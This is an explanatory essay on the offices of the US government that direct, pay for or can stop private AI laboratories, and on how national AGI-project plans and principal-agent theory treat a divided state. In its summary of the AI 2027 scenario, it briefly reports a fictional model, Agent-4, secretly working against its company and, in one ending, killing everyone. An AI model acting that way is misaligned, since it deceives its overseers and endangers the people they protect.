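# Competing Principals Inside the State Overseeing a Contracted AI Project

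## Which parts of the state can direct, pay for or stop an AI contractor?

A contracted AI project is work on advanced artificial intelligence that a government directs and private laboratories carry out, under a contract or similar agreement. Governments have long bought aircraft, satellites and code-breaking machines this way. In the United States, a few private companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, build the most capable AI systems, and the federal government relies on them for models it does not build. The government is made up of many offices with separate budgets and legal powers, and they often want different things from the same laboratory.

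In economics and political science, a principal is a body with the right to direct, pay, check or stop someone who works on its behalf, and an agent is the one who does the work. For example, the owners of a block of flats who disagree about slate and tile for a new roof might vote and give the roofer one instruction. They are a collective principal, meaning several actors who must agree among themselves before they can instruct the agent. But the insurer that pays half the bill wants a fire-resistant material, and the city's building inspector can halt the job if the scaffolding looks unsafe. Neither needs the owners' consent. The roofer therefore works under common agency, in which several principals, each acting for itself, try to steer the same agent.

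In a contracted AI project, the agent is usually a private laboratory. Congress is the clearest collective principal, because the House and the Senate must pass the same text before it becomes law. The Defense and Commerce Departments are more like separate principals, since each deals with the laboratory under its own powers. They are also agents of the president, who can dismiss their heads, and of Congress, which funds them.

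### No single national AI project

As of early December 2026, the United States has no single national AI project, only a collection of contracts, testing agreements and coordinating bodies. No office employs the laboratories' researchers, sets one programme of work for all of them or holds one budget for it. The Energy Department's Genesis Mission, a programme for applying AI to science, works through partnerships with companies and does not run them.

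In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The office was renamed the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026, and its programmes and partnerships continued as before, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). President Trump had ordered federal officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence"; in the Marine Corps' guidance on the order, the two terms cover the same technologies. Outsiders have had trouble following the change, and Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that experts have urged the Pentagon to publish more about the renamed office, as its predecessor did.

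The testing agreements are looser. Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements neither covered every leading laboratory nor provided for publishing the results. On 2 June 2026, Trump added a broader scheme in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under it, a developer may volunteer a model for government examination for up to 30 days before its first release to trusted partners.

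The government has added three coordinating bodies since the summer, none of which sets a laboratory's research programme. Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that reports to him and his chief of staff. Its charter, according to Cybernews's *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*, has it recommend action under existing powers. On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes its job as organising the department's AI cases, preventing conflicts between prosecutors in different offices and acting as the point of contact with the president's task force. The Treasury is responsible for the third body, a clearinghouse for software flaws that Trump ordered in June, but the Congressional Research Service noted that the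 department made no specific request for money to run it in the 2027 budget.

Agencies sometimes act together. On 2 December the White House's cyber office, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint statement about discoveries by AI companies that weaken some of the cryptography now in use. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026), the agencies assessed the discoveries together with the companies and found no immediate, widespread threat. This cooperation on one problem fell short of a common project.

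### The bodies and their levers

The table lists the state bodies that matter most to a laboratory. Some can pay it, some can stop its work, and a few can do both.

| Body | Lever | What the lever does to a laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| President | Orders to agencies; appointment and removal of their heads; the Defense Production Act | Changes what agencies ask of the laboratory; under the act, can push government orders ahead of its other customers |
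| Defense Department | Contracts; exclusion of suppliers | Brings in revenue and military users; exclusion ends that work and can frighten off other defence contractors |
| Director of National Intelligence | The national intelligence budget; decisions on contracts for intelligence systems | Affects how much intelligence agencies can spend on models, and whether they may keep a particular supplier |
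| NSA | Classified tests of cyber capability; the decision on which models count as "covered" | Marks a model as one the government wants to examine before release |
| Commerce Department | Tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI); export licences | Tests can expose faults before release; a licence requirement can take a model off the market overnight |
| Congress | Money, statutes, confirmation of officials, subpoenas | Can create binding duties, starve a programme of funds, or compel testimony and documents |
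| Courts | Review of agency action; injunctions | Can suspend a measure against the laboratory while a case runs, or strike it down |

A presidential order instructs officials, and it affects a company only through what those officials then do. Three days after the June executive order, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in the military and intelligence agencies. The memorandum told agency heads to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the administration's AI policy. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law at George Washington University, pointed out in Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* that the administration would still have to implement the policy company by company and contract by contract. Nand Mulchandani, a former chief technology officer of the CIA, similarly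 said that the result depends on the contract officials write.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a president reach a company directly. He can make a firm accept defence orders and fill them ahead of its other business, and he can demand information from industry. President Biden used the information power in October 2023 to make developers of the largest models report on their safety tests. It is unsettled whether a president can use the priority power to make a laboratory retrain a model or drop its conditions of use. Congress has to renew most of the act every few years, so the president's powers under it depend partly on another principal.

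The Defense Department has the powers of a customer and some others. It can end a contract for default if the supplier fails to perform, and the supplier may then have to cover the cost of a replacement. It can also end a contract for convenience if the government no longer wants the work, in which case the government pays for what the supplier has already done. Finally, it can declare a company a supply-chain risk, as it did to Anthropic in early 2026. This is a finding that the supplier endangers national security, and it shuts the supplier out of certain government work. The government's argument for strong powers is that troops depend on these systems, and Trump's memorandum requires agencies to make sure that no company can switch off, degrade or secretly alter them. Laboratories, however, may not want their products used for purposes they consider dangerous. Anthropic had refused to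 allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *White House Orders AI Push Across National Security Agencies*.

The Commerce Department can test a company's AI models through CAISI, a unit of NIST, if the company agrees, but its export-control officials can restrict access to models without the company's consent. On 12 June 2026 Commerce barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for every customer, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the company restored Fable 5 to customers on 1 July.

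The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) judged the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 its most likely basis. Commerce regularly uses that act to send chip makers private letters telling them they need a licence for a particular customer, but it had never before used it so broadly. Anthropic said the weakness that prompted the order was minor and also found in other models.

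Ten days before the Commerce order, Trump specified in Executive Order 14409 that nothing in the section on testing authorised mandatory licensing of new models. The disclaimer applied only to that section, and a later clause in the Federal Register text preserves any authority the law already grants to each department or its head. Commerce's export powers were therefore unchanged.

The same clause, which also closes the June memorandum, bears on whether the executive agencies count as one principal because they all sit under one president. They do in the sense that he can overrule or dismiss most of their leaders. But Congress has given many powers to named officials, who can use them without asking him first. He also has to notice a disagreement before he can settle it, and until he settles it, a laboratory faces two officials with separate powers.

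Congress and the courts stand outside that hierarchy. Congress can write binding rules where the president has chosen voluntary ones, and the Congressional Research Service pointed to a bill that would require tests of certain models before deployment. Passing a statute takes both chambers, but a single committee can hold a hearing or issue a subpoena, so a laboratory may have to answer to a committee long before Congress passes a law. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicted that the Democratic majorities elected in November would start investigating AI companies.

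Courts act only when someone sues. Both June documents end with a standard clause that they create no rights anyone can enforce against the government in court. A laboratory therefore cannot sue merely because an agency ignored the memorandum; it must claim that the agency violated a statute or the Constitution. Anthropic has two lawsuits under way over its exclusion.

### The NSA's two chains of command

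The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's classified networks. It sits inside the Defense Department, yet its director answers to two superiors.

One chain runs to the defence secretary. The U.S. Code's *Responsibilities of Secretary of Defense pertaining to National Intelligence Program* requires the secretary to keep the country's signals intelligence running through the NSA, unless the president or the National Security Council directs otherwise. The other chain runs to the director of national intelligence, who oversees all the intelligence agencies. The same section requires the secretary to make sure that the department's agencies in the National Intelligence Program carry out the intelligence director's policies and resource decisions. Much of the money comes through this second chain. The intelligence director draws up the programme's annual budget and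 presents it to the president with any comments from department heads, under the U.S. Code's *Responsibilities and authorities of the Director of National Intelligence*.

The NSA director works under the "authority, direction, and control" of both the under secretary of defense for intelligence and security and the director of national intelligence, according to written answers that Tim Haugh, then the nominee to run the agency, gave the Senate Armed Services Committee (2023). Under an agreement of May 2007, the under secretary is also the intelligence director's chief adviser on defence intelligence and reports directly to him in that role, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains. When the NSA (2026) announced a new deputy director in January, it said that the defence secretary and the intelligence director had jointly chosen him, with the president's approval.

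The NSA director also commands Cyber Command, the military's force for operations in computer networks. Haugh defended this arrangement to the Senate Intelligence Committee (2023), arguing that a split would give the NSA a poorer view of Cyber Command's operations and slow their joint work. A later presidential memorandum lets the director issue emergency directives across the government to protect its most sensitive computer systems, according to HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems*.

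The double chain matters to laboratories because Trump has put the NSA at the centre of model testing, and his two June documents place the agency differently. In the executive order of 2 June, the defence secretary acts "through" the NSA director, who decides which models count as covered after consulting CISA and several White House and Pentagon officials, but the order does not name the director of national intelligence among them. The memorandum of 5 June several times lists the NSA director as a separate party alongside the defence secretary and the intelligence director, and makes all three jointly responsible for a strategy on AI risk. When a laboratory hands over a model for classified testing, who instructs the NSA therefore depends on which document its officials are working from. The intelligence director has since gained another route to influence. Fortune's *Trump names national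 intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that Clayton, who holds the post, also leads the Super Intelligence Force.

The president is above both chains and can remove the NSA director. Trump fired Haugh in April 2025, and the agency had no permanent head until the Senate confirmed General Joshua Rudd by 71 votes to 29 on 10 March 2026 (Richman, 2026, *Senate Confirms Lt. Gen. Joshua Rudd to Lead National Security Agency*). Before the vote, the Senate Intelligence Committee asked Rudd how he saw the role, on the premise that directors had done the job differently depending on what the president wanted from them (*Additional Prehearing Questions for Lieutenant General Joshua M. Rudd*, 2026).

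### How two bodies can lawfully send opposite signals

Under the June memorandum, the defence secretary decides about contracts for the Pentagon's systems, the intelligence director about those for intelligence systems, and other agency heads about those for their own classified systems. Suppose a laboratory sells the same model to the Pentagon and to an intelligence agency, and its terms forbid certain military uses. The secretary concludes that the laboratory has shown a repeated pattern of defying the policy and ends its Pentagon contracts. The intelligence director accepts that finding but grants a waiver, which can last up to a year, because he considers the model necessary for national security. Both officials have followed the rules, and the laboratory can keep supplying the intelligence agency after losing its Pentagon contracts.

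Breaking Defense reported that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos model while the administration was cancelling the company's contracts elsewhere. The memorandum's division of labour is hardest to apply at the NSA, because the agency belongs to both the Defense Department and the intelligence community, and either superior could plausibly claim the decision.

An agency head who grants a waiver must report it in writing to the president's science and national security advisers within 30 days. The waiver has already taken effect by then, and the White House text gives neither adviser the power to refuse it. If the defence secretary and the intelligence director still disagree, only the president can order them to give the laboratory the same answer.

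## What do plans for a national AI project assume about the government?

The best-known plans for a national AI project date from 2024 and 2025, before the government's dispute with Anthropic. They differ on whether the United States should merge its laboratories into one project, but most treat "the US" or "the government" as a single actor with one set of aims. Scholars of international relations call this the unitary-actor assumption.

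Writers tend to fold their assumptions about the government into other claims, where they are easy to miss. For example, a common argument is that a country with a big lead over its rivals can slow down and make its AI safe. That depends partly on time, since a project that is a year ahead can lose three months and still come first. But it also depends on somebody in charge wanting to use the months that way and getting the rest of the government to accept it.

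### Who would run the project?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be in charge of building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. He expected the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily and to work with the Defense Department much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does. He thought this would be safer than leaving the work to private companies, because startups cannot keep out Chinese spies and a chief executive who controlled superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government.

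Aschenbrenner calls for "a sane chain of command" but does not name the people in it. He expects Congress to approve the money and act as a check. In a footnote, he suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's key officials, because Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project. He does not choose between the defence secretary, the Energy Department and a new agency, or explain who would prevail if they disagreed. He lists all this as an open question and complains that hardly anyone had worked on it.

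The gap still matters because his two reasons for relying on the government are in tension. He trusts it with so much power because courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders keep it in check. He also thinks it could handle an emergency that changes every week, because it would act under a single command. He doesn't explain how a project could have both those checks and a single command.

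The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, made a shorter proposal in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). According to MeriTalk, the first of the report's 32 recommendations was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the Commission described as AI at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains. Congress would give the executive branch money and the power to sign multiyear contracts with AI and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give the industry's supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority for government defence orders.

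That proposal puts nobody in charge of the programme. General Leslie Groves ran the wartime project, but "the executive branch" includes the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the Commerce Department, all of which could become customers of the same laboratory. Two of the commissioners, Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken, discussed the proposal with Axios (2025) the following February.

The Commission's recommendations did not discuss AI safety. It argued that the United States should develop the technology before China, and a divided government could probably still help with that. If the Pentagon and the Energy Department each pay for a training run without consulting the other, work on both goes faster, and the two departments need to agree only if they want to slow down.

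AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors, comes closest to naming the people in charge. It is written as a story, and they stress that it is a forecast, not a recommendation. A fictional company, OpenBrain, leads the AI race, and about 250 people know what its newest models can do. A footnote lists 50 government officials among them: 15 from the White House, ten each from the Defense Department, the Energy Department and CISA, and five from the government's AI testing institute, the predecessor of CAISI. None come from Congress or the courts, which Kokotajlo and Lifland describe as too slow, too uninformed, and too divided or deferential to the president to stop the project.

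In the story, a whistleblower then reveals that OpenBrain's best model, Agent-4, may be working against the company. The White House expands its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. Later the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AI projects of five rival companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The committee then has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president, which makes it a collective principal, like Congress.

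### Would a divided government spend its lead on safety?

Aschenbrenner's third argument for a national project is that private laboratories would struggle to "spend some of our lead" on safety, because each would fear that the others would carry on. To illustrate, he asks what "we" should do if tests suggest that the next model might be dangerous and a three-month delay would help show whether it is, but intelligence reports indicate that China has stolen the current model and is racing ahead.

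In the actual government, that decision would involve several offices. CAISI and the NSA would have test results, the director of national intelligence would have the reports about China, and the Pentagon would be waiting for the model. They could all be honest and competent and still give different answers.

When agencies disagree about whether to pause the project, the outcome depends on the decision rule. If the project continues unless every agency agrees to pause, one agency that wants the model can prevent the delay, however large the American lead is. If each new training run needs every agency's consent, one worried agency can stop the run, and a divided government would pause more often than a united one. A lead still gives a divided government time, but whether anyone uses that time for safety depends on a rule that neither Aschenbrenner nor the Commission provides.

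In AI 2027, the committee votes 6 to 4 to slow down, so one member changing sides would have produced a tie. In the ending where OpenBrain carries on, the AI eventually kills everyone. After the vote to slow down, the members who want to go faster are still strong, and OpenBrain does not shut Agent-4 down immediately. The company loses its lead over the main Chinese laboratory because of the slowdown, and it starts to recover only because it has taken over its rivals' computing power.

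Kokotajlo and Lifland treat division within the government more realistically than Aschenbrenner's chapter does, but they make Congress and the rival companies oddly obedient. Congress sends subpoenas and then does little more than approve payments for people who have lost their jobs. The rival companies' chief executives accept the takeover in return for a place in the project. Kokotajlo and Lifland admit in a footnote that it would be "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the executives resisted. Anthropic's lawsuits over its exclusion from government work suggest that at least one executive might resist.

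They also notice an advantage of division that the argument about leads leaves out. In their story, the Oversight Committee ends up controlling the most powerful AI in the world, and they think it is more likely to hand that control back if it is split. Members who favour democracy could warn the press or Congress, and Congress would have real influence because the AI systems would not all be working for one side. The disagreements that nearly prevent the slowdown might therefore also keep the committee from ruling everyone else.

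*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar, Tom Davidson and colleagues at the research institute Forethought, examines whether a single project would extend the American lead over China. Merging Western laboratories would pool their computing power, which might put the United States further ahead and give it longer to pause around the time AI reaches human level. But China might merge its own laboratories in response, or try to slow the United States by blockading Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips. A single project would probably also be more bureaucratic and less inventive.

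They add that even if the lead did grow, politicians who had merged the laboratories to beat China would find it harder to justify a pause. Of the five texts, this one most clearly distinguishes having a lead from using it. But they still treat the government as one decision-maker, because the obstacle they describe is a political story that the whole government would have told the public.

They tentatively conclude that a single project would be a bad idea because it would concentrate power. Part of their reasoning holds whether or not the government is united. Having only one project would leave fewer outside experts who could recognise wrongdoing and had an incentive to expose it.

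Another part of the paper's argument does depend on treating the government as a single actor. The paper argues that a single project would become closely tied to the government, partly because the government has limited attention and "there's only one President", and draws the project as a small circle inside a larger one for the US government. In practice the project would sit inside one or two agencies. Power would be less concentrated than the drawing suggests if other agencies could watch the project, and more concentrated if they couldn't, because most of the government would then be outside the circle too. The paper asks what would stop a central project from ignoring its checks and balances once it was powerful, and looks for the answer in rules such as limits on political lobbying. It doesn't consider whether a rival agency with its own budget might do the job better.

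### Does the case against racing need a united state?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reject the race to artificial superintelligence (ASI) altogether. They start from two of its supporters' assumptions, that ASI would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and care most about survival. They argue that a country which believed this should be afraid to race, because its rivals might attack before it finished, it might lose control of the ASI, and whoever controlled the ASI could dominate the country from within.

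They describe the resulting situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as it trusts the other to do the same. In their example, both countries score 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. If *p* is the chance that the other side holds back, then holding back scores 10*p* on average and racing scores 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine, so even a fairly suspicious government should cooperate.

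These payoffs treat the US and China as single actors, but Katzke and Futerman point out that a company, a project leader or part of the national security establishment might control the ASI. They count such a group's power over the rest of the country as a disaster for the country, but the group itself may not. Suppose the leaders of a security agency value winning the race alone at 12 instead of 2. The 12 is invented, but any number above 10 gives the same result. At any level of trust, racing is now worth 1 + 11*p* to them, which is more than the 10*p* from keeping to the treaty. If they make the decision, the United States races, and China, once it realises this, does better by racing too. Both countries end up with 1 when they could have had 10, although most Americans would have preferred the treaty.

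Differing beliefs within a government cause the same trouble as differing interests. In another of their examples, the United States puts the chance of losing control of its own ASI at 10 per cent, and the chance that China will build one if America doesn't at 20 per cent. Since it regards the two outcomes as equally bad, it builds. This assumes that the government shares one set of estimates. If the Pentagon puts the chance of losing control at 10 per cent and the government's testers put it at 30, then by the same reasoning the Pentagon would go ahead and the testers would stop.

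Dropping the assumption that the state is united weakens their hope that states would keep to a treaty with little enforcement, because an agency may gain from cheating even when its country does not. Their proposals for checking compliance are less affected, because an ASI project would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, whichever part of the government ordered them. Their warning about power inside the country does not depend on the assumption.

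### The defence of the assumption

Katzke and Futerman have a good answer to some of this. They assume that states are rational and united only because advocates of a race assume it, and they show that the argument for racing fails even under that assumption.

A more general defence also comes from Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) is the standard statement of the approach they use. Waltz knew that governments have internal quarrels, but he left them out because a theory has to leave things out, and he wanted to explain broad patterns, such as why great powers arm against each other. He did not claim to predict what one government would do in a particular week. His defence works well for Katzke and Futerman's question about how rival countries put pressure on each other, but much less well for Aschenbrenner's question about whether officials would delay a training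 run by three months.

The practical defence is that the president can settle disputes. He can dismiss most agency heads, and the United States has kept its nuclear weapons under one chain of command for decades. Aschenbrenner adds that emergencies make people pay attention and act. In early 2020 much of the country was ignoring Covid, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved trillions of dollars. But he also predicts that the government would respond to AI late and clumsily, as it did at the start of the atomic project, when Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 to support his research.

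This argument is strong for disputes that reach the president. On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace on a routine mission to collect air samples. Nobody doubted President Kennedy's authority over the Air Force, but the flights had continued while he was trying to avoid a war. Graham Allison, a political scientist, argued in a 1969 article on the crisis that government actions often result from such routines and from bargaining between officials, and that it can be a mistake to explain them as the choices of a single mind.

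If the president did settle every dispute, the government would act as one, as the plans assume, but the agencies meant to check the project would all answer to the same person. Katzke and Futerman, as well as the Forethought researchers, fear this concentration of power. Anyone who wants a project that can pause quickly but cannot fall under one person's control has to explain which disputes the president may settle alone.

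### Replies and revisions in 2025 and 2026

Some later plans pay more attention to the question. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) has a section on the chain of command and a shorter one on who would own the project, though its contents page gives much more space to security. The AI 2027 team has become more openly critical of the committee in its original scenario. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (2025) calls the committee's extreme concentration of power a "less-than-desirable" part of the ending. The team's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026), makes two main changes, neither of them about the government. It gives OpenBrain two competitors only a month behind it, and it changes what happens after OpenBrain learns that its model is misaligned.

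In Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), Hadshar and her colleagues turned to projects shared between countries. On Forethought's podcast, Hadshar discussed the membership and voting rules that might make a US-led coalition workable. Such rules address disagreements between governments, but each government would still have to decide internally how to vote. Forethought has no current plans to continue the work.

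Research on races between countries has mostly kept the older approach. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a mathematical model to study when self-interest would lead countries to accept a moratorium on superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) builds on Katzke and Futerman's paper. That approach is reasonable for studying how countries respond to each other, for the reasons Waltz gave.

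Aschenbrenner's predictions about the government have not come true so far. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach (2026) found that as of May 2026 the laboratories had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars and the government had not used the Defense Production Act for such a project, although some of the deadlines run to 2027 or 2028. Most of Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts were doing much better. The technology has been arriving roughly on his schedule, but without the single chain of command that he expected to control it.

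## What does theory predict when one contractor answers to several principals?

A laboratory without a single chain of command has to weigh what several bodies want and what each can do to it. Economists and political scientists have modelled this situation since the 1980s, mostly for regulated firms and government bureaus, so their conclusions apply to AI laboratories only where the same assumptions hold.

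### Several principals paying for the same work

In *Common Agency*, Bernheim and Whinston (1986) imagine several levels of government that tax the same firm and each want it to pollute less. None can see what happens inside the factory, but all can measure the pollution. Each announces its tax without consulting the others, and the firm adds up the taxes and decides how to run the factory.

Bernheim and Whinston call a firm's relationship with its tax authorities intrinsic common agency, because the firm never chose them. Common agency is delegated when the principals choose it, as when several manufacturers hire the same sales broker. An AI laboratory is in both positions, because it can decline a Pentagon contract but can't opt out of the Commerce Department's export rules.

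Bernheim and Whinston proved that rival principals together pay the least that would induce the agent to act as it does. If a cheaper combination of offers would work, any one of them could cancel out the others' offers and put that combination in place. But they may induce the wrong action. They do as well as a united government if the agent is risk-neutral, is indifferent between actions, or already prefers the action they would have chosen together. In most other cases they do worse.

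Risk matters because pay both rewards work and determines who bears the losses when things go wrong, as Holmstrom and Milgrom explain in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. If a department pays a laboratory according to how well its model performs in the field, the laboratory's pay depends partly on its work and partly on luck. A cautious laboratory will want extra money for bearing that risk. Stronger incentives make the laboratory work harder, but the department must also pay it more to accept the added risk.

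### Why incentives get weaker as principals multiply

The economist Avinash Dixit used this theory in *Power of Incentives in Private versus Public Organizations* (1997) to explain why public organisations tend to have weaker incentives than private firms. The underlying result takes a few lines to derive if every payment is linear, meaning a flat fee plus a fixed rate for each unit of results.

Suppose the laboratory puts effort *e* into making a model reliable, which costs it *ce*²/2. The principals see a result equal to *e* plus random noise with variance σ². Principal *i* values each unit of the result at *b*ᵢ and pays *a*ᵢ for it. The values sum to *B* and the rates sum to *A*, the total incentive the laboratory faces. Each unit of effort earns the laboratory *A*, and the marginal cost of effort is *ce*, so it chooses *e* = *A*/*c*. The laboratory also dislikes risk, so a payment that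 varies with the result is worth *rA*²σ²/2 less to it than a certain payment with the same average, where *r* measures its risk aversion.

A single principal can set the flat fee so that the laboratory is only just willing to sign, which means the principal ends up bearing the cost of the effort and the risk. It therefore chooses *A* to maximise

*BA*/*c* − *A*²/(2*c*) − *rA*²σ²/2,

and the best choice is *A* = *B*/(1 + *rc*σ²).

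With *n* principals, each one takes the others' rates as given and maximises what it and the laboratory gain between them. For principal *i*, the others' payments to the laboratory, *A* − *a*ᵢ per unit, count as part of that joint gain. Solving the same kind of problem gives

*a*ᵢ = *b*ᵢ − *rc*σ²*A*.

Adding this up over all *n* principals gives *A* = *B* − *nrc*σ²*A*, or

*A* = *B*/(1 + *nrc*σ²).

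Each principal deducts the full cost of the laboratory's risk from its own incentive rate, so four principals deduct it four times. A principal that lowers its rate reduces the laboratory's risk and can cut the flat fee to match, so it keeps the whole saving. The laboratory then works less hard, but the other principals bear most of that loss.

For example, suppose the principals' values add up to 12 and *rc*σ² is 0.5. One principal would offer a total incentive of 8. If two principals share the 12, the total falls to 6, and if four do, it falls to 4. Each of the four values a unit of reliability at 3 but pays only 1 for it. Although they all want the same thing, they get half the effort that one principal would.

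The table shows the total incentive as a share of the work's value to the principals (*A*/*B*). The size of *rc*σ² depends partly on how noisy the results are.

| Number of principals | Results easy to measure (*rc*σ² = 0.05) | In between (*rc*σ² = 0.5) | Results hard to measure (*rc*σ² = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

Going from one principal to four cuts the contractor's incentive by an eighth when results are easy to measure and by two thirds when they are hard to measure. A customer can check a model's score on a coding test in an afternoon, but may not learn for years whether the laboratory made the model safe or kept its weights from being stolen. So if the formula is even roughly right, having many principals weakens a laboratory's incentive to do safety and security work much more than its incentive to improve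 test scores.

### When the principals want opposite things

The derivation also holds when a principal's value is negative. Suppose the Pentagon gains 10 from each extra unit of military use that a laboratory permits, while a House committee loses 6, so their values add up to 4. With *rc*σ² still at 0.5, the total incentive is only 2, because the Pentagon offers 9 per unit and the committee threatens to take away 7. The Pentagon alone would have offered 6.67. A committee can't fine a laboratory, but it can embarrass the chief executive in public or press for cuts to a programme, which may have as much effect as a fine.

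If the committee lost 10 per unit instead of 6, the two offers would cancel out exactly. The laboratory would act as it would have if neither principal had made an offer, even though both were exerting a lot of pressure.

A principal can also weaken an incentive for something it doesn't care about. Suppose a testing body values safety work at 12 per unit and the Pentagon values it at nothing, but both can attach money to the result. The formula gives a total incentive of 6, with 9 from the testing body and −3 from the Pentagon. For example, the Pentagon might promise to cover part of any penalty the testing body imposes and pay the laboratory a little less in return. The laboratory would bear less risk and the Pentagon would save money, but the laboratory would put less effort into safety. US defence agencies can already indemnify contractors against unusually hazardous risks under a 1958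 statute, Public Law 85-804. If only the testing body could attach money to safety results, the total would rise to 8.

Bernheim and Whinston suggested two ways to recover the gains lost to rivalry among principals without getting them to agree. In the first, somebody above the principals pays each of them according to the result, so that each feels the whole gain and not only its own share. That person must not make offers to the agent. The president looks like a natural candidate for this role, but the Defense Production Act lets him deal with a laboratory directly. In the second, a middleman takes offers from all the principals and deals with the agent for them, and the principals must not go around the middleman.

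### How well the incentive formula fits a laboratory

The weakest assumption is probably that the contractor is risk-averse. A company with much larger commercial sales might not care whether its Pentagon agreement pays $150 million or the full $200 million. In that case *r* is close to zero and the number of principals hardly matters. The formula fits larger threats, such as a supply-chain risk designation, better than ordinary contract payments, because a designation can frighten off other customers.

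Linear payments are also a simplification. Government contracts are usually closer to all or nothing, since the laboratory either keeps the contract or loses it. Some principals can only reward, and others can only punish. *Reform for Sale*, by Lefebvre and Martimort, models interest groups that pay a policy-maker to pass or block a reform. Their competition was efficient only if a group that the reform hurt could collect money from the policy-maker. When money could only go from the groups to the policy-maker, the groups free-rode on each other. CAISI is even more constrained, since it can neither fine a laboratory for a bad result nor pay it much for a good one.

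The formula omits private customers, who reward capable and convenient models whatever the government does. If the incentives from a laboratory's official principals cancel out, the laboratory will probably follow the market.

### The zone of discretion

The economists' models are about how hard the agent works, while political scientists have been more interested in what the agent can do without being overruled. *Who Controls the Bureaucracy?* (Hammond and Knott 1996) traces the freedom of government agencies to the difficulty their principals have in agreeing to overrule them. An agent's zone of discretion is the range of choices that its principals cannot agree to overturn.

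A scale of permitted military use runs from 0, where a laboratory forbids all military use of its models, to 100, where it forbids none. Suppose the president wants 80, the middle member of the House 40 and the middle member of the Senate 55, and each prefers a policy closer to their own position. Only a statute can change the laboratory's terms, so all three must agree to any change.

If the laboratory chooses 60, the policy survives because the president will not accept anything lower and the two chambers will not accept anything higher. Every other point from 40 to 80 also survives. If the laboratory chooses 20, all three principals would rather have 40 and can pass a law to get it. The Senate's position does not affect the zone because it lies between the other two. A laboratory that prefers 20 should therefore choose 40, the nearest policy that its principals will not overturn.

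Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Suppose the members whose votes would complete a two-thirds majority for stricter limits are at 65 in the House and 70 in the Senate. Both would vote to lower any policy above 70, whatever the president thought, so the zone shrinks to between 40 and 70.

Elections can move the zone even if the laboratory does nothing. If the House shifts from 40 to 20 and the president stays at 80, the zone widens to between 20 and 80 (ignoring overrides). The new Democratic majorities in Congress may have this effect, because they are likely to disagree with the president more than the old majorities did. A change of president could narrow the zone. If the new president is at 30, the House at 40 and the Senate at 55, the zone runs from 30 to 55, and a laboratory at 70 is no longer safe. All three would prefer any point between 40 and 70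 to the laboratory's position, and they would probably settle between 40 and 55. A laboratory that expects the president's party to lose may therefore want to avoid the top of the zone, even while the current president would protect it there.

The zone can also shrink when principals bargain over several issues together. Suppose a second scale measures how much government testing a laboratory accepts before it releases a model, with the president at 20, the House at 60 and the Senate at 90. A laboratory that chooses 45 on military use and 25 on testing is inside the zone on both scales. But if the principals care equally about distance on both scales, all three would prefer 60 on military use and 40 on testing. The president accepts more testing in return for more military use, the House accepts more military use in return for more testing, and the Senate prefers both changes. So a laboratory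 that is safe on each issue separately may still be overruled by a package deal, such as the annual defence bill.

### When one body can act alone

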